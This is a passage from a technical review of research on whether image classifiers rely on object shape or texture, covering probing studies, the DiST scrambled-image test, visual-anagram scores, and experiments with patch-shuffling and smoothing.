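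Tolerance of damage like this may raise a network's scores on both shuffled and stylised pictures, whichever cue it relies on. It could explain much of the transformers' lead on both, since attention can give more weight to the tokens that still contain useful information. Shuffling and stylisation cannot separate this tolerance from reliance on a particular cue. Tests that change only the arrangement of parts, without leaving seams or unfamiliar surfaces, are better suited to this.

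### Separating objects from their background

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests for shape information in a network's internal features instead of its answers. The researchers froze 25 ViTs and trained linear classifiers, or probes, on these features. They trained the probes to predict whether each patch of a photograph belonged to the main object or the background, excluding patches that contained both. The researchers then kept the outlines but filled the object and background with random textures or plain colours, and applied the same probes without retraining. The table gives the share of patches that the probes labelled correctly for five of the networks.

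| Network | Training task | Photographs | Random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | Filling in hidden patches and words, then naming objects | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| CLIP-L | Matching pictures with captions | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| DeiT-3-L | Naming objects | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| AugReg-B | Naming objects | 97.2% | 89.8% |
| FlexiViT-B | Naming objects | 95.8% | 85.8% |
| Guess from patch position alone | – | 79.8% | 79.8% |

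The values in the last row are high because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Probes on several networks lost almost no accuracy when the textures changed, so these networks must encode objects by something other than their usual texture. Networks trained only on classification tended to lose the most, which suggests that this training encourages reliance on texture in transformers as well as in CNNs. DeiT-3 did better than the others in that group, so the training recipe matters too.

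Some of these scores could come from a simple rule. On the randomly textured pictures, a rule that is given the true outlines and picks the object by region area gets 94.4% of patches right, more than the probes did for nine of the 25 networks. The researchers therefore also tested random shapes surrounded by background, with sizes and positions chosen to make such rules less accurate. On these, the area rule scored 66.0% and guessing from position scored 72.1%, while the probes scored between 78.7% and 98.6%. Most networks also tended to treat a region that bulges outwards as the object, though more weakly. They showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions, and people may or may not use symmetry as a cue.

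These results are good evidence that many ViTs represent the outlines of objects, but not that they use those outlines to classify objects. A probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, and the researchers say that their method supports no conclusion about how a network uses it for other tasks. Outlines are also easier to find in the test pictures than in cue-conflict images, because the object and background usually have different textures, whereas style transfer gives both the same texture. A network could separate a cat from its background in a test picture and still classify a cat with elephant texture as an elephant.

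## Tests that change only the arrangement of parts

A network can resist stylisation without using global shape. If it recognises owls by their eyes, and stylisation leaves the eyes recognisable, it will still label the image "owl", and would do so even if the eyes were next to the feet. To test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts, researchers need to change the arrangement and leave the parts intact.

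In 2018, Baker and colleagues disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept their local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for the ordinary shapes. When the researchers altered the local contours and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects. The networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, are old, and neither had trained on stylised pictures.

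Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, applied the same reasoning to stylisation. They point out that cue-conflict scores measure the use of global shape only if a network must rely on either texture or global structure, but it could also rely on local shape. To look for reliance on local shape, they made sensitivity maps, much like Zhang and Zhu's salience maps. For a ResNet-50 trained on photographs and stylised pictures, the maps of an owl often highlighted little more than one eye, and the same eye stood out in several painted versions. A few example maps are weak evidence, and a map does not show how a network combines the pixels it responds to, so the researchers also built a test with a score.

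### Picking the odd one out

The Disrupted Structure Testbench (DiST) contains 2,400 ImageNet photographs, each with two scrambled versions. Wen and colleagues made the scrambled versions with Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis, which keeps a photograph's local detail but loses its layout. The two versions differ because each starts from different random noise. The subject sees all three pictures and has to pick the odd one out, which is the original. Guessing is right one third of the time.

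Thirty-two people completed a total of 16,800 trials. In each trial, they saw the three pictures for 800 milliseconds, had another 1,200 milliseconds to answer, and got no feedback. To keep people from simply learning to look for the intact photograph, the researchers inserted an extra trial after every ten, with an intact picture, its mirror image, and a scrambled picture as the odd one out. People scored 85.5%, not counting these extra trials.

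For a network, the researchers take the feature vector F(I) that its final layer produces for each picture I, and calculate the average cosine distance from each picture to the other two:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(1 - \frac{F(I_i)\cdot F(I_j)}{\lVert F(I_i)\rVert\,\lVert F(I_j)\rVert}\right)$$

The network chooses the picture with the largest D. Suppose the original is at distances 0.4 and 0.5 from the scrambled versions, which are 0.2 apart. Then D, the average distance to the other two pictures, is 0.45 for the original and 0.30 and 0.35 for the scrambled versions, so the network gets the trial right. In general, it succeeds exactly when the two scrambled versions are closer to each other than either is to the original. A change in layout is therefore not enough, because the layout also differs between the scrambled versions. The scrambled versions must share some property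 that the original does not have, such as containing no recognisable object.

| Network | Shape bias, cue-conflict images | DiST score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) only | 81%, as Geirhos and colleagues measured it | 52.6% |
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L, trained with labels | 53.8% | 68.5% |
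| ViT-B, DINO | – | 74.9% |
| ViT-B, masked autoencoder | – | 93.7% |

DINO trains a network without labels by making it produce matching features for different views of an image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) also learns without labels, by filling in hidden patches. Neither network has a classifier, so neither can identify the object in a cue-conflict image.

The SIN-trained network had the highest shape bias of the networks compared but did worse on DiST than the ordinary ResNet-50. Among the transformers trained with labels, larger models had a higher shape bias but did not score higher on DiST. Both results support the claim that resisting a change of texture differs from being sensitive to layout. However, the SIN-trained network was trained only on images with painted textures, while DiST images have photographic ones, so some of its 17-point deficit may come from unfamiliar input.

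A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet photographs plus either stylised or scrambled pictures. In the scrambled version, the network had to treat "scrambled owl" as a separate class from "owl", which doubled the number of classes to 2,000.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on stylised pictures | DiST score |
|---|---|---|---|
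| Photographs | 76.1% | 26.1% | 69.4% |
| With stylised pictures | 78.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
| With scrambled pictures | 77.7% | 24.9% | 98.6% |
| With both | 77.8% | 52.2% | 98.7% |

Stylised training doubled accuracy on stylised pictures but added only four points on DiST. That gain is uncertain because the photograph-only network was a standard downloaded model with a different training recipe. Training on scrambled pictures raised accuracy much more on DiST than on stylised pictures, and the two kinds of training combined without interfering. Wen and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are independent. Their ten-class pilot study supports this less clearly, since training on scrambled pictures also raised accuracy on stylised pictures, from 54.4% to 71.6%. The 98.6% is a weak measure of shape because the same algorithm made the training and test pictures, so the network may have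 learned to spot traces of the synthesis.

### What feature distances show about classification

DiST compares a network's features by cosine distance and does not test how the network classifies pictures. A classifier computes a weighted sum of the final features for each class, so a feature that contributes a lot to cosine distance can have little or no effect on the classification, and one that contributes little can have a large effect. A high DiST score therefore shows that the features differ between intact and scrambled pictures, but not that the network would use the difference to tell an owl from a cat.

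This matters most for the MAE network, which has the highest score in the table and cannot classify. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, repeated the test with newer networks and measured how scores change when a network learns to classify. Networks trained with MAE scored above people, and so did ConvNeXt, a CNN, after the same kind of training. Retraining networks to label ImageNet photographs lowered their scores, whether they were first trained with MAE or with CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. A ConvNeXt trained with MAE and then with labels scored 69.8%, about the same as the ordinary ResNet-50.

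The loss happens late in the network. In vision transformers trained with labels, Li and colleagues found that some early attention heads separated intact from scrambled pictures almost perfectly, but that the scores declined towards the output. They conclude that training with labels leads a network to drop layout information it has already extracted. Results from Wen and colleagues fit this conclusion. They trained a small network to predict where a patch came from, given only the transformer's internal vector for that patch. The position stayed easy to predict at every depth with MAE, but became harder to predict in the deeper layers of transformers trained with labels.

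Artifacts of texture synthesis may also explain the near-perfect early scores. The synthesis matches local statistics as one VGG network measures them, so the scrambled pictures may still differ from photographs in simple ways that another network can detect, such as residual noise or a lack of long smooth edges. Early layers are well suited to detecting these differences. A BagNet would be a good control, since it should score close to one third if the local statistics match, but Wen and colleagues do not list one among their networks.

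The score also depends on how the features are processed. Li and colleagues set the weakest activations in some middle layers to zero, keeping roughly the strongest fifth to a third. This raised the retrained ConvNeXt's score from 69.8% to 94.6%, and that of an older ConvNeXt trained only with labels from 62.1% to 88.1%.

DiST scores are thus better evidence that a classifier does not depend on global shape than that it does. If its final features hardly distinguish an owl from a jumble of owl parts, its answers probably do not depend much on how the parts fit together. But a classifier may or may not use the difference even when its features capture it.

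### Two animals from the same sixteen tiles

Doshi and colleagues removed the gap between features and classification by giving each arrangement its own correct label. Their test pictures are visual anagrams, in which the same sixteen square tiles form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network can therefore tell the two animals apart only by the arrangement of the tiles.

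They made the anagrams with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, following a text description. At every step the model estimates the noise twice. One estimate is for the picture as it stands, guided by the description of the first animal. The other is for the picture with its tiles rearranged, guided by the second animal. The program puts the tiles of the second estimate back in their original order and adds the two estimates together:

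$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon^{(2)}\big)$$

Here ε⁽¹⁾ and ε⁽²⁾ are the two estimates and Π⁻¹ undoes the rearrangement. Removing the combined noise pushes the picture towards both animals at once. The finished picture is 256 pixels wide, so each tile in the 4 × 4 grid is 64 pixels wide. The descriptions ask for a painting in black paint on a grey background, so that the animal can't be identified by its fur or skin.

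The configural shape score (CSS) is the fraction of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures named correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

There are nine possible answers (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf) and 72 pairs, enough for one of each ordered combination of two different animals. CSS counts only the pairs in which both pictures are named correctly, which random guessing achieves 1/81 of the time, or 1.2%. A network that ignored arrangement completely would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it could name half of all the pictures correctly and still have a CSS of zero.

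### Which networks name both animals

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including ordinary and modern CNNs, networks trained on stylised or adversarial images, BagNets, and transformers trained with labels, with captions or with neither. The table gives some of the networks' scores.

| Network | Training | Pairs right, out of 72 | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | Labels | 2 | 2.8% |
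| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | Labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Matching views of a picture, no labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Matching pictures with captions | 56 | 77.8% |

The best networks approached the score of people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds in a small laboratory experiment. Accuracy on photographs does not explain the differences between networks. ViT-B/16 classifies 76.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and SigLIP 75.0%, but SigLIP named both animals in more than three times as many pairs as ViT-B/16 did.

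With only 72 pairs, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, so small differences between scores mean little. The researchers later made 1,440 pairs and retested all 86 networks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, so the broad ranking is reliable.

Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to training that links parts of a picture to the whole. DINOv2, for example, trains one copy of a network, given a small crop, to match the output of another copy given a much larger crop. Captions also provide such a link, because they describe the whole scene. But these networks had far more training data than the ordinary ones. DINOv2 trained on 142 million pictures, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million, so it is hard to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the amount of data.

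How a transformer encodes position also matters. Versions of ViT-B/16 that encode the relative positions of tokens scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, compared with 23.6% for the standard version, which uses learned position embeddings. This is good evidence that the standard design limits how much the model uses the arrangement of parts, unless the versions were also trained differently.

The two tests rank MAE and DINOv2 differently. When Li and colleagues repeated DiST, DINOv2 scored well below networks trained with MAE. On anagrams, DINOv2 is near the top, and Doshi and colleagues single out MAE's task of predicting missing pixels as not enough to make a network use arrangement. Part of the explanation may be that an MAE network has to be trained on labels before it can name an animal, and that training lowered its DiST score. A network can evidently keep detailed information about layout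 without using it to recognise objects.

### Stylised training and the masked pictures

Stylised training substantially raised the shape bias of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but Doshi and colleagues found that it had little or no effect on the networks' CSS. They found the same pattern with stronger adversarial training and with sparse activations, in which only a layer's strongest responses pass to the next layer. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and CSS was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

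Their shape bias is not the usual ratio. They corrected it for accuracy:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}} \times \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{all}}}}$$

A network that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has an ordinary shape bias of 80% but scores 0.25 on this version. A network that gives 80% and 20% has the same ordinary shape bias and scores 0.80. The mismatch with CSS therefore does not arise only because the ordinary ratio can give weak and strong networks the same value.

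To find out what stylised training does change, the researchers tested all 86 networks on cue-conflict images with no background texture, the variant Tartaglini and colleagues had introduced. The corrected shape bias rose consistently, even though the networks and the objects' outlines were the same. For ordinary networks, removing the background texture raised it about as much as stylised training did on the original images. Stylised training may raise shape bias mostly by making a network less responsive to texture, including texture outside the object, which does not require representing the object any better.

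They also made attribution maps, which estimate how much each image region contributed to a decision, for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures. The influential regions were often small, richly textured fragments rather than the whole object. This agrees with the owl maps from Wen and colleagues, who used a different method. But the maps are selected examples, so the CSS results, which cover every pair, are stronger evidence.

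### How high-scoring networks combine the tiles

A network might solve an anagram by recognising details that form where two tiles meet, without using the whole animal. The BagNets test this, because their windows can straddle a join but cannot cover much of the picture. They scored close to chance, so small details at the joins are not enough. A larger feature that would not fit in a 33-pixel window, such as an ear on one tile above an eye on the next, could still be enough.

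Doshi and colleagues therefore restricted attention inside DINOv2-B/14, one layer at a time. CSS dropped sharply, especially in the middle layers, when each token could attend only to tokens within one or two steps, but hardly changed when each token could attend only to tokens further away. ViT-B/16, which scores much lower, depended less on distant tokens. The tokens are 14 pixels wide, so two steps cover 28 pixels, less than half of a 64-pixel tile. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs to combine information from beyond a small neighbourhood, but some of the "long-range" attention takes place inside a single tile.

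Comparing internal features gives more direct evidence. The researchers measured how similar a network's features were for a wolf and an elephant when both were made from the same tiles and when they were made from different tiles. In EVA-CLIP, sharing tiles made the features more alike in the early layers but had no effect by the final ones. In ResNet-50, it made them more alike in every layer. Across all the networks, those with a higher CSS were less affected by shared tiles in their last layer (correlation −0.70). Unlike DiST, this analysis connects feature distances to the labels the networks give the images.

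A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separated the features that encode position from those that encode content. In networks with a high CSS, the positional features preserved the image's geometry into deeper layers, while the content features took in information from distant parts of the image. This resembles the earlier result that position remains readable in MAE transformers, though that result suggests that tracking position is not enough for a high CSS.

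### Anagrams compared with patch-shuffling

An ordinary shuffle makes a meaningful arrangement of parts meaningless, whereas an anagram turns it into another meaningful one, so its score has to be interpreted differently.

| | Patch-shuffling | DiST | Anagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The tiles, but with new seams | Local statistics, as a VGG network measures them | The tiles, which fit together in both orders |
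| Correct answer | The original label | The intact picture | A different label for each order |
| Result that suggests use of global shape | Low accuracy | High score | High score |
| Expected score if arrangement has no effect | Close to clean accuracy, apart from errors at the seams | About one third | 0% |

Shuffling tests treat a loss of accuracy on shuffled pictures as evidence that a network uses global shape, but accuracy can fall for other reasons. Zhang and Zhu's underfitted network lost accuracy on shuffled pictures because it was weak. A weak network cannot get a high CSS by failing, since it has to name both animals. A low CSS is ambiguous, because a network may fail to recognise animals painted in black. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can classify individual anagram pictures, which suggests that the paint is not the main obstacle.

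The test also does not measure how much a network relies on arrangement in ordinary photographs. SigLIP can use arrangement when the tiles alone are not enough, but it may still classify most photographs by fur. Patch-shuffling comes closer to measuring that reliance.

### Limits of generated pictures and nine animals

The anagrams are limited to pictures that one diffusion model could draw in one style. The sixteen tiles have to work as parts of both animals, which probably favours simple poses and rules out shapes that need finely detailed parts. Newer generators have not removed this restriction. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) presents a faster, higher-resolution method, S2CO-Anagram, but reports poor results for realistic styles and for jigsaw rearrangements, the kind that CSS requires.

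The choice of categories may matter more. All nine are animals, and Baker and colleagues found that VGG-19 used shape much less for animals than for man-made objects. When they filled silhouettes with the texture of another object, the shape's label was among the network's top five guesses for 7 of 20 man-made objects but only 1 of 20 animals. A test with bicycles, chairs and teapots might give ordinary networks higher scores. It might also change the ranking, and the 1,440-pair set does not settle this because it added pictures but no other kinds of object.

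CSS predicts several other abilities better than shape bias does. Its correlation was 0.81 with accuracy on noisy pictures, against 0.62 for the corrected shape bias, and 0.76 with reliance on the object instead of the background, against 0.32. The networks differ in architecture, training data and general quality, so these correlations do not show that learning to use arrangement would make a particular network more robust.

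## Humans and networks on shuffled and smoothed images

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs, such as texture or the arrangement of an object's parts, and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. Anagrams don't measure these losses. They concluded in a 2025 paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that CNNs trained on ImageNet depend mainly on local shape and much less on texture. Other researchers have since used different distortions and found the opposite ranking.

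### One cue at a time

The experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and airplane. Each photograph was available unchanged and in four distorted versions:

- shuffled on a 3 × 3 grid, to remove global shape
- shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid, to remove local shape
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, to remove texture
- converted to greyscale, to remove colour

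A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x'_p = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{q} e^{-\lVert p-q\rVert^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-\lVert x_p-x_q\rVert^2/2\sigma_c^2}\; x_q$$

Here p is the pixel's position, q runs over a neighbourhood 12 pixels wide, and W is the sum of the weights. A neighbour of a very different colour gets less weight, so the filter averages away small variations, such as the grain of fur, but blurs strong edges less than an ordinary blur does. Burgert and colleagues set σ_s to 75 and σ_c to 170. With these values, distance hardly affects the weights in such a small neighbourhood, but colour does. A neighbour whose colour differs by 170 units gets 61% of the weight of one with the same colour.

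Twenty people took part. Each saw only one randomly chosen version of each photograph, so about four people saw any given version. The timing followed that of the cue-conflict experiment, but people clicked on a category name instead of an outline icon, and they could also click "not clear". The networks received the same pictures.

### Checking what each distortion removes

The researchers checked the distortions with four measures, which compare an original greyscale picture x with its distorted version x̂. Two of them track texture. Local variance (LV) is the average variation in brightness inside small windows, written v below. High-frequency energy (HFE) uses h, the share of the picture's energy that comes from rapid changes in brightness. Both are ratios capped at 1:

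$$\mathrm{LV} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{v(\hat{x})}{v(x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{HFE} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{h(\hat{x})}{h(x)}\right)$$

The other two track shape. Edge similarity compares maps of edge strength from the two pictures. Gradient correlation (GC) compares how brightness changes, horizontally and vertically, at matching positions:

$$\mathrm{GC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{corr}(\partial_h x, \partial_h \hat{x}) + \mathrm{corr}(\partial_v x, \partial_v \hat{x})\big]$$

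| Distortion | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Median filter | 0.399 | 0.316 | 0.584 | 0.429 |
| Box blur | 0.237 | 0.148 | 0.436 | 0.289 |
| 6 × 6 shuffle | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |
| 6 × 6 rotation in place | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |

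Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter because it removed much fine detail and kept most edges in place. The harsher filters remove more texture but also damage shape.

The measures confirm that each distortion mostly affects its intended property, but they don't reliably show how much useful information is left. Edge similarity and gradient correlation compare the same positions in both pictures, so they fall when edges move, even if the shapes are intact. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* by shifting a picture five pixels sideways. Both measures fell substantially, although the object was as recognisable as before. The texture measures, local variance and high-frequency energy, don't separate local shape from texture, because the outline of an eye raises them just as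 a tuft of fur does.

### People keep more than networks under every distortion

The table gives relative accuracy, the fraction of its clean accuracy that each subject kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothing | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
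| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on smoothed pictures and 28% on pictures shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues interpret the loss on shuffled pictures as a sign that the network relies on local shape. They suggest that this reliance may also explain the texture answers in the cue-conflict experiment, since the "texture" in those images includes pieces of contour.

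Training made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, with heavier augmentation and a longer schedule, kept 62% at 6 × 6, so the weakness is not built into the architecture. The ViT's scores are close to those of this ResNet-50, which is evidence against the idea that a transformer's design alone makes it use shape more. CLIP's image network came closest to people.

People also found the 6 × 6 shuffle the hardest, so the order of difficulty is partly due to the distortions themselves. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 20.5% of its accuracy to smoothing, while people lost 2.1%. This CNN therefore depends more on fine surface detail than people do. The claim that CNNs "are not biased towards texture" is about which cues a network relies on most, so it doesn't contradict this difference between networks and people.

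### What the grid size separates

A 3 × 3 grid divides a 224-pixel image into tiles about 75 pixels wide, and a 6 × 6 grid into tiles about 37 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues treat the coarse grid as a test of global shape and the fine one as a test of local shape. This distinction is reasonable on average, because a 75-pixel tile can often hold a whole head or wheel, while a 37-pixel tile is often too small.

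Patch-shuffling is much less reliable for a particular picture, because the tiles have a fixed size in pixels and objects vary in size. A small bird may fit inside one 75-pixel tile with its outline intact, while even the coarse grid cuts up the wheels of a bicycle that fills the frame. The 6 × 6 shuffle also destroys the global arrangement, so its score reflects the loss of both local and global shape.

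A network that used only texture could show the same steep fall between the two grids because of the seams. About 33% of the largest BagNet's 33-pixel windows contain no seam on the 3 × 3 grid, but only 2% on the 6 × 6 grid. A network with 9-pixel windows would be affected less, since 62% of its windows contain no seam at 6 × 6. The ordinary ResNet-50's 28% is therefore good evidence that it needs intact regions of more than a few pixels, but not that it needs them for their shape.

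### Drawing only the tile borders

Burgert and colleagues tested how much damage the seams alone do. They shuffled a picture, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the tile borders, and pasted them onto the unshuffled original, which added a grid of thin, broken lines. They compared this image with the full shuffle on three grids.

| Network | Grid | Borders only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
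| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2 × 2 | 0.950 | 0.921 |
| | 4 × 4 | 0.809 | 0.548 |
| | 8 × 8 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 2 × 2 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| | 4 × 4 | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| | 8 × 8 | 0.554 | 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2 × 2 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| | 4 × 4 | 0.957 | 0.859 |
| | 8 × 8 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

Shuffling did more damage than the borders in every case, so Burgert and colleagues are right that the borders alone do not explain the results. But if these scores are relative accuracies and the effects add, the borders account for 42% of the ordinary ResNet-50's loss at 4 × 4 and 49% at 8 × 8, and for 80% and 68% of the loss for the ResNet-50 with the modern recipe. Only ConvNeXtV2 tolerated the borders well at every grid size.

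The pasted lines imitate real seams imperfectly. They put two strips of foreign pixels inside a continuous region, which creates more edges than a seam does, so the control may exaggerate the damage. But the picture on either side of a line still belongs together, whereas a real seam joins unrelated content. The researchers also did not run the control on the 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids used to compare networks with people, although the 6 × 6 result would probably fall between the 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 results.

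### Training pictures with pasted rectangles

Many modern training recipes include CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each covers. Networks trained this way are exposed to many images in which straight borders separate unrelated content. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between the training augmentations and test distortions may affect their results.

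Their lists of training settings allow a rough check. Of the 12 networks they tested, eight trained with CutMix and four did not.

| | Networks | 6 × 6 shuffle, range | 6 × 6 shuffle, mean | Smoothing, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CutMix | 8 | 0.437–0.758 | 0.643 | 0.902 |
| Without CutMix | 4 | 0.217–0.423 | 0.289 | 0.836 |

Every network trained with CutMix kept more accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle than every network trained without it, and the two groups differed much less on smoothed images. Three of the four networks without CutMix had used other strong augmentations, so heavy augmentation in general does not explain the difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups also differ in architecture and the researchers compiled the training settings from papers, model cards and code, with no exact CutMix setting for two of the transformers.

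*On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2021) tested the effect more directly. Networks trained with CutMix, or with FMix, a similar method that pastes irregular regions, kept more accuracy on shuffled pictures than ordinary networks did, though their cue-conflict scores were similar. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks tended to label shuffled pictures "truck", presumably because the straight tile edges resembled the sides of a truck. A network can therefore lose accuracy on this test because the tile edges count as evidence for a wrong class, or gain accuracy because it has learned to ignore them.

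Familiarity with straight edges cannot be the whole explanation. The ResNet-50 with the modern recipe was trained with CutMix, yet the 8 × 8 border lines reduced its accuracy to 0.554, almost the same as the ordinary network's 0.540. Its advantage appeared only when the tiles had moved. CutMix may therefore help mainly by teaching networks to recognise an object from one part while unrelated content fills the rest of the picture. That would improve their use of local evidence and explain why the network copes with shuffling without relying any less on local shape. Kim and colleagues found that networks trained with modern recipes are also better at recognising isolated line drawings, which contain no tiles.

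### Pictures that a ResNet-50 found easy

Burgert and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to select most of the 800 photographs. For each category, they took the validation pictures that the network classified most confidently, while balancing the subclasses, and added pictures by hand for airplane, knife and oven. Pictures classified so confidently probably show large, clear objects with several good cues. When one cue is removed, a network can still use the others, so it looks less dependent on each cue.

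An additional analysis covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes without this selection. A ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy on smoothed pictures and 24% on pictures shuffled at 6 × 6, compared with 80% and 28% on the selected pictures. The loss from smoothing almost doubled, from 20% to 38%, while the loss from shuffling rose only from 72% to 76%. Some of the increase must come from the harder task, since a network choosing among 1,000 classes has to tell similar breeds of dog apart, and coats matter a great deal for that.

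The ranking stayed the same, with the network losing more accuracy to shuffling than to smoothing in 88.0% of classes. But a 38% loss from smoothing is too large to support the claim that texture matters little to ImageNet classification. The network relied unusually heavily on texture for classes such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, the sidewinder rattlesnake, the American alligator and the bath towel.

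### Photographs, medical images and satellite views

Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests on five datasets of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five of land seen from above. They used a ResNet-50 with only basic augmentation on all fifteen and corrected the scores for chance.

On photographs, shuffling did the most damage, and smoothing and greyscale did little. On medical images, greyscale caused the largest losses in most datasets, as one would expect when a diagnosis depends on the colour of a stained cell or a skin lesion. The chest X-rays have no colour, so greyscale had no effect on them. On aerial and satellite images, smoothing lowered accuracy substantially in all five datasets, and greyscale also caused notable losses. Shuffling did less damage on medical and aerial images than on photographs because farmland and tissue samples have no fixed arrangement of parts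 to disrupt.

Some of the difference between the three groups of networks comes from their initial weights. The photograph networks started from ImageNet weights, except the one trained on ImageNet itself, while the medical and aerial networks were trained from scratch. When the researchers also trained the photograph networks from scratch, they became more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour. Aerial networks that started from ImageNet weights degraded up to 20% less when texture or colour was missing and up to 7% more when shape was missing. The groups still differed, so the kind of image also matters, but a fair comparison needs the same starting point for all three.

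A few of the medical results are also weak evidence. The skin lesion network classified 79% of pictures correctly, but its average accuracy across classes was only 54% because it did much better on common lesions. The correction for chance assumes that all classes are equally common, so it does not account for this.

### How hard to smooth

The bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture by the researchers' own measures, and Kim and colleagues object that the test does not fully account for low-level texture. A stronger filter could reverse the ranking of cues for the same network.

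Heinert and colleagues used much stronger smoothing when they made separate shape and texture versions of photographs. Their method, edge-enhancing diffusion, repeatedly spreads colour along edges while limiting its spread across them. After 16,384 steps, most surface detail is gone and the main contours remain. Each texture version has 32 irregular cells that average about 40 pixels across, close to the 37-pixel tiles of a 6 × 6 grid.

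A ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 98.9% of the unchanged pictures correctly, 32.6% of the smoothed ones and 84.8% of the shuffled ones. It therefore kept 33% of its clean accuracy after smoothing and 86% after shuffling. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Burgert and colleagues' experiment kept 80% and 28%, respectively. The two experiments give opposite rankings of the cues for similar networks.

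Differences in smoothing strength probably explain much of the gap between the smoothed scores. The shuffled scores are harder to reconcile, because the pieces were about the same size. Heinert and colleagues used different pictures and no 50% confidence rule. Their cells have slanted borders instead of forming a regular grid, and random pieces can repeat an informative part of the object. Their ResNet-101 may also have been trained with a different recipe. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

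Jiang and colleagues tried to remove the problem of strength by matching the distortions. They argue that a fall in accuracy mixes two things, the network's reliance on a cue and the amount of class information that the distortion destroys. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) estimates the second in four steps:

1. Describe every picture with hand-designed features that record the strength of patterns at several scales in 21 regions.
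2. Use the clean pictures to find the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Describe the distorted pictures by the same combinations, and divide the spread between categories, S_B, by the spread within them, S_W, to get the separability J.
4. Compare the result with that for the clean pictures.

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}, \qquad \mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{distorted}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

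If separability falls from 2.0 to 0.5, for example, the SDI is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 pictures using Burgert and colleagues' procedure, then applied blur and smooth warping at many strengths. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

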